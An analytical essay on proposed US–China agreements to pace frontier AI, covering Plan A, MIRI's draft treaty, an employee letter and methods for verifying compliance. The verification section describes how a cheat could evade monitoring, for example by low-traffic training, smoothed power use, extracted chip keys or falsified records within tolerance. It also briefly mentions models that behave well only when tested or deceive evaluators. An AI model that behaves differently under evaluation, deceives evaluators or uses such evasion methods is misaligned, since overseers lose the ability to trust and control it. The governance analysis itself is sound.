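According to *Executive summary*, an outsider's account of the plan, the two governments would first declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training runs. Companies could probably keep running their existing models. American and Chinese auditors would then enter the companies that design and make AI chips, and trace older chips through sales records. Alexander reports an estimate that the auditors could find 98.5% of the chips. The chips would go to licensed data centres that both sides could inspect, using monitoring equipment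 that would take a year or two to develop.

After long negotiations, training would resume under a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same rate. Companies would publish their methods but keep their model weights secret. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work out how to control more powerful ones.

| Step | What America gives up | What China gives up | Could they undo it? |
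|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and pause training | The chance to extend its lead | The chance to catch up, and secrecy about its chips | They could resume training, but not recover the secrets |
| Admit auditors to chip companies | Much of its control over the supply of chips | Secrecy at Huawei and SMIC, its leading chip firms | Mostly |
| Build new data centres within the rival's reach | The safety of its most valuable machines | The same | Only by destroying or losing the machines |
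| Publish research | Its lead in methods | Little, while it is behind | No |
| Raise the ceiling together | The chance to win the race | The chance to overtake | Yes, by racing again |
| Give trusted AI the final say over nuclear launches, around 2040 | Human control of its arsenal | The same | Perhaps not |

The last step would conflict with the Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons. In Alexander's description, an AI system would control the missiles and would refuse to launch them if ordered to do so for no reason.

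Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect China to agree because it shares American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. A critic of the project doubted this, arguing that China already leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else, and that a rising power may not believe that being about eight months behind in AI threatens its future. One of the plan's authors conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, but said America would then have more reason to want a deal. On this reasoning, the leading country always has the least reason to sign, and that is currently the United States.

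### If one side stops complying

Under the plan, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. If either side caught the other cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres. A country about to lose its machines could also blow them up itself. Both would then fall back on stored chips, in roughly the proportions they held before the deal. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

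*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that Mongolia and Canada are sovereign countries, not convenient pieces of land. It adds that machines so easy to destroy could tempt either side to strike first or during a false alarm.

The plan would also make failure more dangerous. Forethought points out that computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another factor of 100 by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, the explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. If it would have taken a year without the deal, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that needed a few days to confirm a violation could be too late to respond.

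A country that was cheated might also decide not to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that fires first expects the other to fire back. Under Plan A, fear of retaliation would also discourage the victim of cheating from enforcing the deal, because it would lose its own data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could replace them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. NVIDIA has already lobbied successfully against limits on its exports, and the pressure against destroying all this would be far greater.

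China would have a particular reason to hesitate before carrying out its threat. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35%. After mutual destruction, the stored chips would restore the old shares of 8% for China and 80% for the United States, so China would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. Because China would lose ground to the United States whichever side carried out its threat, the arrangement might deter Chinese cheating better than American cheating, which is the reverse of what most critics of a treaty worry about.

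Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but governments would have to delegate an attack on foreign soil to AI.

Governments may also disagree when nobody has cheated. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The president and Xi shout and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. The critic of the AI Futures Project asked why either power would put its economy at the other's mercy without an agreed way to settle such disputes. Radar can show that a missile is in the air, but experts might argue for days over whether a training method is dangerous. The author who replied said the project would welcome a better procedure, and that full transparency would be better than the present situation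 even if governments had to improvise.

The plan's supporters do not expect the deal to be secure. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, or nearly 7% a year. The co-author puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal, or is on track to, at about 20%. Nobody has data for such estimates, but they imply that the deal's designers consider its collapse more likely than undetected cheating.

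### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asks for much less than Plan A. Reuters reported that the signatories came from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with support from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. The signatories wanted Washington to help develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* emphasises this distinction and endorses the request.

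The signatories gave the same reason for international action as ControlAI. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). But their request contains no membership threshold, penalty or ceiling on capability, and does not mention China.

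This makes the letter compatible with almost any later agreement. Plan A needs monitoring equipment that does not exist yet, and a government could pay to develop it without committing to a deal. If talks failed, the government would have lost some money but none of its lead. But American officials could fund the research for years without ever using it.

The AI Futures Project has since become more open to starting with domestic rules. Its *How to pace the US frontier* says it may be good to adopt these first and then extend them abroad, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy.

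### Whether Beijing could rely on Washington

China also has grounds to object that America would not comply. In 2015 Iran agreed with China and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Obama had never submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could leave it without anyone's approval.

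A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty got 48 votes in 1999. Even after the Democrats' victory in November 2026, a treaty on AI would still need many Republican votes. A president could instead ask both houses to approve an agreement by simple majorities, but a later president might abandon it.

Even the Senate's consent does not make a treaty permanent. In 2002, without a Senate vote, President George W. Bush withdrew from a treaty with Russia that limited missile defences. Beijing has also benefited from presidents' freedom to leave treaties. When President Jimmy Carter recognised the People's Republic, he ended America's defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress.

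Some agreements have survived changes of president. In 2010 the Senate approved New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The treaty lasted under Obama, Trump and Biden until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired in 2026. Alexander uses this history to argue that Plan A's signatories should aim to finish their work within a decade or two, before the deal falls apart.

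American policy on AI has been less steady. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* contrasts the Biden administration's view that the AI race could be led, though not necessarily won, with Trump's aggressive dismissal of global governance. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander call the Anthropic episode a setback to stable American governance of AI. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably wonder whether an American promise to supply chips would last as long as the treaty.

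Plan A relies more on hostages, in this case American data centres in Mongolia, than on promises. A new president could denounce the deal, but the data centres would still be there. This might reassure Beijing about a president who wanted to cheat, but not about one who was reckless. The critic of the AI Futures Project suggested that China might refuse the arrangement for fear that an unstable American president would set off the destruction for no good reason.

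Negotiators could reduce the damage from a broken promise by starting with steps that are easy to reverse. Each country could pause its largest training runs for three months, and renew the pause only after checking that the other had complied. Publishing research would come much later, because it cannot be undone. For the same reason, China would want to withhold the locations of its military data centres until the United States had complied for some years, preferably under more than one president.

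## MIRI's draft treaty: checking compliance by counting chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty based on the idea that two governments can agree to count each other's chips even if they distrust each other's promises. Its four authors work at MIRI, and its fifteen articles are the most detailed text that any of these campaigns has produced. Scher and colleagues expect China and America each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so officials from both countries would locate the chips and monitor what their owners do with them. The July 2026 version (Scher and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original limits on training and on groups of chips.

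The authors estimate that an American halt would gain only about six months, and a halt by America and China alone perhaps a couple of years before a company elsewhere caught up. Their plan therefore has the two powers lead a coalition that would bring in or restrain everyone else, possibly for decades. They admit that America would lose its lead, people would miss out on some useful AI, and secrets might leak to inspectors. They also admit that neither government was worried enough to sign in mid-2025.

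### The ban and the council of two

Article I forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. It also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it.

Article II defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Washington would only have to prove how much computation a Chinese laboratory had used, not what the laboratory intended.

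An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would organise inspections and update the limits, subject to a veto by either power. Its head could tighten a limit alone in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either government could therefore stop the limits from keeping pace with any improvements in training methods.

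Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing would not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest treating its chips the way its nuclear materials are treated. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

### Three limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
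| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, with approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

In the monitored band, a developer would have to let officials examine all its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the training run in writing, and the technical body could pause it later if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

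Developers in both countries have already trained models above the top limit. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running those models. The draft separately limits further training because developers have released many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall the copies, but the authors think governments can prevent large changes to them.

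Scher and colleagues use computation as a proxy for an AI system's ability. They set the limit low because they are unsure how much computation would make a system dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable systems with the same amount of computation.

### Finding the chips and watching them

Under Article V, each government would have to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would own enough chips to have to register them. Chips count as one group if they share a building, have very fast connections or work together on a task. Under this definition, a developer could not avoid registration by splitting one project across several buildings.

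Governments would have 120 days to find these groups of chips and bring them into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller groups would move to a shared site, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Officials would oversee the destruction of broken chips so that nobody could report a chip as scrapped and then repair it.

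Manufacturers' sales records would show where most chips went. Satellites can identify sites with more than about 10,000 chips by their size, heat and electrical equipment. Inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which use as much power as a large data centre, to check that nobody had converted one to hold chips. For smaller sites, officials would pose as buyers on the black market and interview technicians who install cooling systems.

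The authors' timetable takes the largest groups first, because those could break the training limit soonest.

| Size of group, in H100s | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for finding groups of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The smaller groups in the table would be found just in time, but groups between those sizes might not be. A group of 900 chips could stay hidden until day 100 and by then have done nearly eight times the forbidden amount of training. The two-year target for the smallest groups also conflicts with the 120 days that Article V allows, so negotiators would have to change one of them.

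Article VI covers new chips. Inspectors would track them from the factory to a declared site, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile enough chips for a sudden race.

Under Article VII, inspectors would check what the registered chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the work that owners had declared. They could also require slow connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so a site with slow connections could run models for customers but not train a large new one. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. Much of the equipment for remote checks is still immature, so inspectors would need to be on site at first.

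Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Neither power would be likely to sign without this concession, but each would suspect the other of hiding forbidden work at those sites.

### What 16 unregistered chips could do

A developer that wanted to avoid the register could own exactly 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues assume that it uses FP8, a compact number format in which an H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that each chip averages half that speed, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴.

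16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

The authors call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. If a secret developer used a slower, more common number format and ran the chips at 40% of their top speed, the run would take about five years. The resulting model would be weaker than several that anyone can already download.

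The rule for older models gives less protection, because the same 16 chips could do 10²³ FLOP of further training on a downloaded model in 73 days.

Suppose somebody finds training methods ten times more efficient. The chips run no faster, but the developer needs only 10²³ operations to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Those operations also take 73 days. Over the full two years, the developer could do the equivalent of a 10²⁵ run by today's methods, roughly the scale at which GPT-4 was trained.

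Such a gain might come soon. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability in language models falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, methods become ten times more efficient in just over two years and a hundred times more efficient in just over four.

| Efficiency of training methods | Time for 16 chips to match today's 10²⁴ run | Registration limit that would restore the two-year delay |
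|---|---|---|
| Today's | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 10 times better | 73 days | 1.6 H100s |
| 100 times better | 1 week | 0.16 of an H100 |

MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the computing power of most home computers, so 0.16 of an H100 is about one home computer. Within five years, inspectors would have to register home computers to keep the original margin. MIRI doubts that this is possible and thinks it would be wrong anyway.

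Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, according to the same research. A similar jump could leave the registration limit badly out of date before officials knew about it.

### Restricting research

For these reasons Article VIII restricts research as well as machines. The restrictions cover research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Officials would allow some of this work under supervision and ban the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Scientists could still develop AI for specific jobs, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs.

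MIRI proposes to enforce these limits by keeping track of AI researchers. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in organisations that might be doing banned work. Developers in the monitored band could use only approved training methods, so an unfamiliar method in a declared run would be evidence of secret research.

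This would probably catch a large programme. Scher and colleagues concede that it might miss a few people with ordinary computers who are working on a different approach to AI. By their figures, sixteen unregistered chips can also complete a run of 10²² FLOP in a week, so a small team could try about 50 new training ideas a year without telling anyone. Some ideas work only in large models, but a team could still learn a lot from small ones.

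MIRI replies that most researchers want a legal, respectable job, so ending the funding and publication of such work would stop most of it. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else, as Western governments did with Soviet nuclear scientists. This argument is good for companies and universities, but weaker for a state that offers its scientists a secret laboratory, a salary and a patriotic reason to work there.

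American compliance might be a problem too. The US government has treated some privately produced nuclear information as secret since 1946, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine that wanted to publish the design principles of the hydrogen bomb. An American researcher could go to court to challenge a ban on publishing training methods, and a Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask what would happen if the researcher won.

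The Chinese government could silence its researchers more easily, but outsiders would have more trouble confirming that the researchers had stopped working. Tracking scientists would also give an authoritarian state a useful power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse it, but they think the current race is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

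### Inspections, spies and informants

Article X relies heavily on national intelligence agencies. The United States and China would each try to catch the other violating the treaty, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Neither country could interfere with the other's satellites or hide sites from them.

Under the draft treaty, people who reported secret chips or training runs would have legal protection, and other member countries would offer them and their families asylum. MIRI expects people inside a secret project to fear superintelligence themselves, which would give them a reason to report it. China would have to promise not to punish an engineer who told Americans about a Chinese military laboratory, and the United States would have to promise the same to an engineer who told China about an American one. Either government might sign the treaty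 and still prosecute an informant as a spy. An engineer who expected that would need to leave the country before talking.

Members could also ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The host would have to open it within 24 hours, and inspectors could search vehicles leaving in the meantime. But the Executive Council would first have to agree by consensus, so China or America could veto an inspection on its own territory. This is a serious flaw, because the treaty is meant for countries that distrust each other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modelled, an accused country cannot block an inspection by itself.

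The other side would still learn something from a refusal, and inspectors at declared data centres would not need a new vote each time. The veto matters most for undeclared sites, where a cheat would put its chips. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If American analysts suspected 200 buildings, inspectors would need ten years to visit them all. Negotiators could remove the veto and raise the limit, but both governments would then have to admit foreigners to places they wanted to keep secret.

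### What China would gain and give up

China would get an equal vote with the United States, although it is behind in AI and has far fewer chips. A Chinese inspector could block any American training run in the monitored band, and American companies would have to stop training the larger models that keep them ahead. This would be a very good offer for a government that feared superintelligence and expected to lose the race to build it.

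China could also buy chips more easily, because sales between members would normally be approved. That would undo much of current American policy. Washington would keep a veto over sales of the machines that make chips, because a country could use those for many years after leaving the treaty.

In return, Beijing would have to declare its chips, including smuggled ones, and admit American inspectors to its data centres and chip factories. It would also have to set aside the AGI research in its five-year plan and restrict research on making better AI chips. The restriction on chip research might be the hardest condition to accept, because Taiwan's factories are ahead of China's and a freeze on new manufacturing methods would preserve a gap that Beijing has spent heavily to close. The draft leaves unclear whether a Chinese company could still develop methods that a Taiwanese company already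 uses.

The cap on training would cost America more than a freeze at current levels, though American companies would keep their better existing models.

To leave the treaty, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, hand over or disable its registered chips and chipmaking machines. It could still face military action if it later tried to build superintelligence. MIRI concedes that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions. China or the United States could leave without giving up its chips and dare the other to respond.

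### Countries that refuse to join

Article I obliges members to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from building superintelligence. Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would be watching, though members could cut off that access too. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join once America and China had. Most countries have no chip industry, so membership would be their only reliable way to get new AI chips.

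Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the treaty's starting point, answer the objection on the book's website, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* Their short reply is "Not if they understand the threat." They argue that countries sometimes take terrible risks but do not deliberately destroy themselves. They point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons.

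They accept that some leaders may misjudge the danger. A reckless government might build superintelligence if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone would die. In that case, they expect a coalition of major powers to make the attempt too dangerous. If the leaders of America, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed that their lives depended on stopping superintelligence, few other leaders would want to defy them.

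This answer is convincing for small countries once the great powers agree, but it does little to settle whether China would agree. In the two-player game described earlier, a government that put the risk at 5% would race whatever its rival did, so the argument depends on persuading Beijing that the risk is much higher. North Korea is also an awkward example, because fear of destruction has stopped it from using nuclear weapons but not from building them, and the treaty forbids building.

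### Hidden chips and open defiance

Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. They consider sites with 10,000 chips fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They argue that even if old chips soon become a small share of the total, the unmonitored ones will still matter, because the danger depends on how many there are.

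If inspectors found 99% of the smuggled chips, 1,000 would remain even on the lower estimate. Those chips could pass the forbidden training size in 12 days and do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, but they would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁷, the much higher limit that Aguirre proposed. The low cap therefore leaves room for some missed chips, as long as training methods do not improve. If the methods became a hundred times more efficient, the 1,000 chips could match a 10²⁷ run in four months. The treaty can therefore work with imperfect counting only if its limits on research, which are the hardest rules to check, are also effective.

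A government might also break the treaty openly by expelling the inspectors and starting to train the same day on chips they had already counted. A training run on 100,000 H100s would pass the forbidden size in under three hours, though it would need about four months to reach 10²⁷ operations. The draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That is fast for diplomacy, but nobody knows how much training is dangerous, so it is unclear whether it would be fast enough.

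MIRI considered proposing that the world's AI chips be destroyed and the factories that make them closed. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to stop it. MIRI decided that the benefits of existing AI justified having less warning of a violation, provided that governments checked carefully and were willing to act.

The draft also depends on existing AI being fairly harmless. In August 2025, MIRI judged that existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. If such systems could do a large part of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that benign AI work is hard to tell from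 dangerous work. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were already worried about automated research, so this part of the draft may need revision.

### Using force against a nuclear power

Article XII sets out how members may respond to a country that appears to be building superintelligence. They would normally begin with trade restrictions, sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb them.

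Any such action would have to be necessary, proportionate and limited to the AI project. The attacker could not annex territory or overthrow the government. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the Executive Council would review the action. Other members, including the target if it had signed, would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack.

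One member could decide alone to attack a suspicious building, but a challenge inspection needs the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, so the treaty would give either power more freedom to bomb the building than to inspect it. The council's review would be a limited check, because it also works by consensus and the attacker could block any criticism. Like ControlAI, the draft calls such attacks self-defence, on equally weak legal grounds. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely similar draft on the book's website, comes with an admission that its authors are "not well-versed in international law".

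The precedents Scher and colleagues cite are not reassuring either. They are the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and unlike China, Iran and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A Chinese government that had already broken the treaty would hardly feel bound by its promise not to retaliate, and it would feel even less bound if it had been wrongly accused.

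Wrong accusations could easily outnumber right ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2% chance in a given year that China is running a secret project, and that American intelligence would raise the alarm in 80% of years with a project and 5% of years without one. About three alarms in four would then be false. An inspection could settle many of those cases, which is another reason to remove the veto.

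The authors reply that leaving force out of the text would not prevent its use, because a government that believed a foreign laboratory was about to kill everyone would probably attack whether or not a treaty allowed it. They think an explicit warning would deter cheating and make a misunderstanding less likely. MIRI adds that the draft is meant to prevent war by giving frightened governments alternatives to try first, such as inspections and a dispute procedure. Abecassis describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

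This reply is reasonable if both governments are frightened, because attacks would then be possible even without a treaty, and inspections would give each side a chance to find out that its fears were wrong. It is weaker if only one is frightened, because a Chinese government that thought superintelligence was far-fetched would see Article XII as permission for America to bomb its data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement might lead to war if the offending country escalated, and they think saving humanity would justify it. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear war would not agree.

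Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option that they left out of the draft. Each country could install switches that can permanently shut down the chips in the other's registered data centres. The United States could then stop a Chinese training run without a missile strike, but China could also shut down American companies' chips during an unrelated dispute. The switches would be useful if a government expelled inspectors, but not against a secret site, where nobody would have installed them.

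## Whether cheating could be detected: a US–Chinese paper and negotiators' doubts

The agreements that ControlAI, the AI Futures Project and MIRI propose would all depend on each government being able to tell whether the other was cheating. On 24 November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It describes three complementary approaches the two countries might take, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The researchers concede that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing, and work with officials and companies.

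The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that organises the IDAIS meetings, published the paper. The authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, two Chinese scholars of international relations, so some established scholars in China are at least willing to discuss inspections with foreigners. The subject also seems fairly safe. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests verification as research that rivals could share without helping each other build dangerous AI. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both papers, so these are not independent opinions.

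### Turning a promise into something an inspector can check

If both governments promised to keep AI under human control, no inspector could check that they were doing so, and the two sides might not mean the same thing by it. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that words such as "controllable" can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners.

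Shih and colleagues therefore look at how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims. For loss of control, the steps might be:

1. Humans must be able to correct or shut down every AI system.
2. To that end, neither country will train a model above an agreed size.
3. Each country has declared every large group of chips on its territory.
4. In October, the chips at a particular declared site ran existing models for customers and trained nothing above the limit.

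Inspectors can test the claim about October by taking measurements at that site. To test a country's claim that it has declared all its chips, they have to search for undeclared sites, and measurements at the declared ones are little help.

Size is also only a rough guide to danger, so both governments could pass every inspection and still fail to prevent the disaster they feared.

### Oversight by people inside the laboratory

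Oversight-based verification relies on people with access. Dario Amodei, for example, wants an outside evaluator inside each leading company. The evaluator would have the same access as an employee while a model was in training, and would test whether the model had reached an agreed danger level.

A person in that position could notice things that instruments would miss, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, or a manager who keeps one project out of the records. The evaluator would also see most of the company's secrets. Neither OpenAI nor a Chinese laboratory is likely to give that access to the other country's officials. Each government could appoint its own evaluators and send their reports abroad, but then Washington would have to trust a Chinese evaluator's report on a Chinese laboratory.

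This kind of oversight would need new law but hardly any new technology. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms. Those powers come from rules on services offered to the public in mainland China, so they might not cover a military laboratory. China's latest safety framework lists self-improvement and deceiving evaluators among the risks of AI, but it is only guidance. Neither Chinese nor American law gives an independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory.

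American and Chinese officials still depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, warns that such reports cannot replace outside checks. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal an undeclared site.

NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, sees a lasting imbalance between the two countries. It argues that Beijing likes the idea of AI arms control because American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. NIPP offers little evidence of this intention, but the two countries do differ in the way it describes. An American engineer who discovers a secret project can go to a journalist, a senator or a judge, while a Chinese engineer has no comparable protection. If a treaty relied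 on employees to report violations, Beijing would therefore learn more about American projects than Washington would about Chinese ones.

### Proof that keeps the model secret

Proof-based verification would let a developer show what its computers had done without handing over the model. Dong argues for this approach in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay on the website of Tsinghua's security centre. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. That would suit both Beijing and American companies, since both worry that inspectors would be spies.

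One method repeats small parts of a training run. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives inspectors a hash of each copy. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, but any change to the file changes the hash, so the developer cannot rewrite the record later. Inspectors choose some intervals at random. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training from the start of each chosen interval and checks that the result matches the next saved copy.

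If the developer falsified 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks would find at least one of them with this probability:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

In a run of 10,000 intervals, the inspectors would have to repeat only 60, or 0.6% of the work. The method is good at catching large frauds, but a developer that falsified one interval in a thousand would escape detection about 94% of the time.

AI chips do not always give exactly the same answer twice, because they may add numbers in a different order. Inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a clever cheat might hide something within that allowance. The trusted computer also has to hold the model while it works, so it would need to sit in a sealed room and report only "match" or "no match".

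Nuclear scientists have built something similar. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts developed instruments that measured plutonium in a closed container and displayed only a red or green light, to keep the warhead's design secret. They demonstrated prototypes, but no treaty inspection ever used one.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for a shared computer. They let an outsider confirm that a calculation followed the stated rules without seeing its inputs. Dong is right that they exist, but producing one for a neural network can take thousands of times as much computing as the original calculation. They are practical for small models but far from practical for the largest training runs.

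All these methods prove what a declared computer did. None can prove that a government has no other computers.

### Taps, meters and chips

Infrastructure-based verification involves monitoring the machines. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests tools such as power monitors and network taps, which are attached to the cables between groups of chips and record how much data passes through.

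An inspector can often tell training from ordinary use by the amount of data sent, without reading any of it. When developers train a large model, different groups of chips usually work on different pieces of text, then combine the corrections that each has calculated for every parameter. In a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections comes to 140 gigabytes, whereas a long written answer to a customer takes up a few kilobytes.

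But developers have found ways to train with much less traffic. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips exchanged data about 500 times less often. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers. The model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, so the chips spend much of their time running the model, as they would for a customer.

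Power use can also point to a training run, because thousands of chips often start and stop work together. Meta has reported that this can change a data centre's power consumption by tens of megawatts in an instant. But operators already smooth out these swings with batteries or dummy calculations to protect the electricity grid, so a cheat could do the same and claim to be protecting the grid.

Chips such as NVIDIA's H100 can also sign statements about the software protecting them, using a secret key stored inside the chip. These statements are convincing only if the chip's owner can't extract the key. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that some Intel servers use to sign similar statements. They needed physical access to the server, but a government that wanted to cheat would have that access to its own servers. Each government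 would also have to trust keys made by the other country's companies, such as NVIDIA and Huawei.

### How ready the methods are

The most optimistic of the careful assessments is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and researchers at many other institutions. Even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, it finds that governments could check compliance with many agreements without speculative breakthroughs, in some cases using only existing hardware. Checking others would require large investments, but the report estimates that inspectors could check the training and use of AI in data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

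The times in the table are rough, and assume that both governments cooperate.

| Method | What it could detect | Secrets it exposes | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | The location and size of sites | In use now |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Dangerous abilities and unreported projects | Nearly everything | Months, once the law allows it |
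| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret sites and deliberate deception | Whatever the staff know | Months to pass a law, years to earn trust |
| Repeating parts of a training run | False records at declared sites | The model, unless a sealed computer does the checking | A few years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | False records at declared sites | Almost nothing | No credible date for the largest models |
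| Network taps and power monitors | Training disguised as customer service | The size and timing of the work | One to three years |
| Security features in chips | Forbidden software and altered records | Very little | Several years, because old chips have to be replaced |

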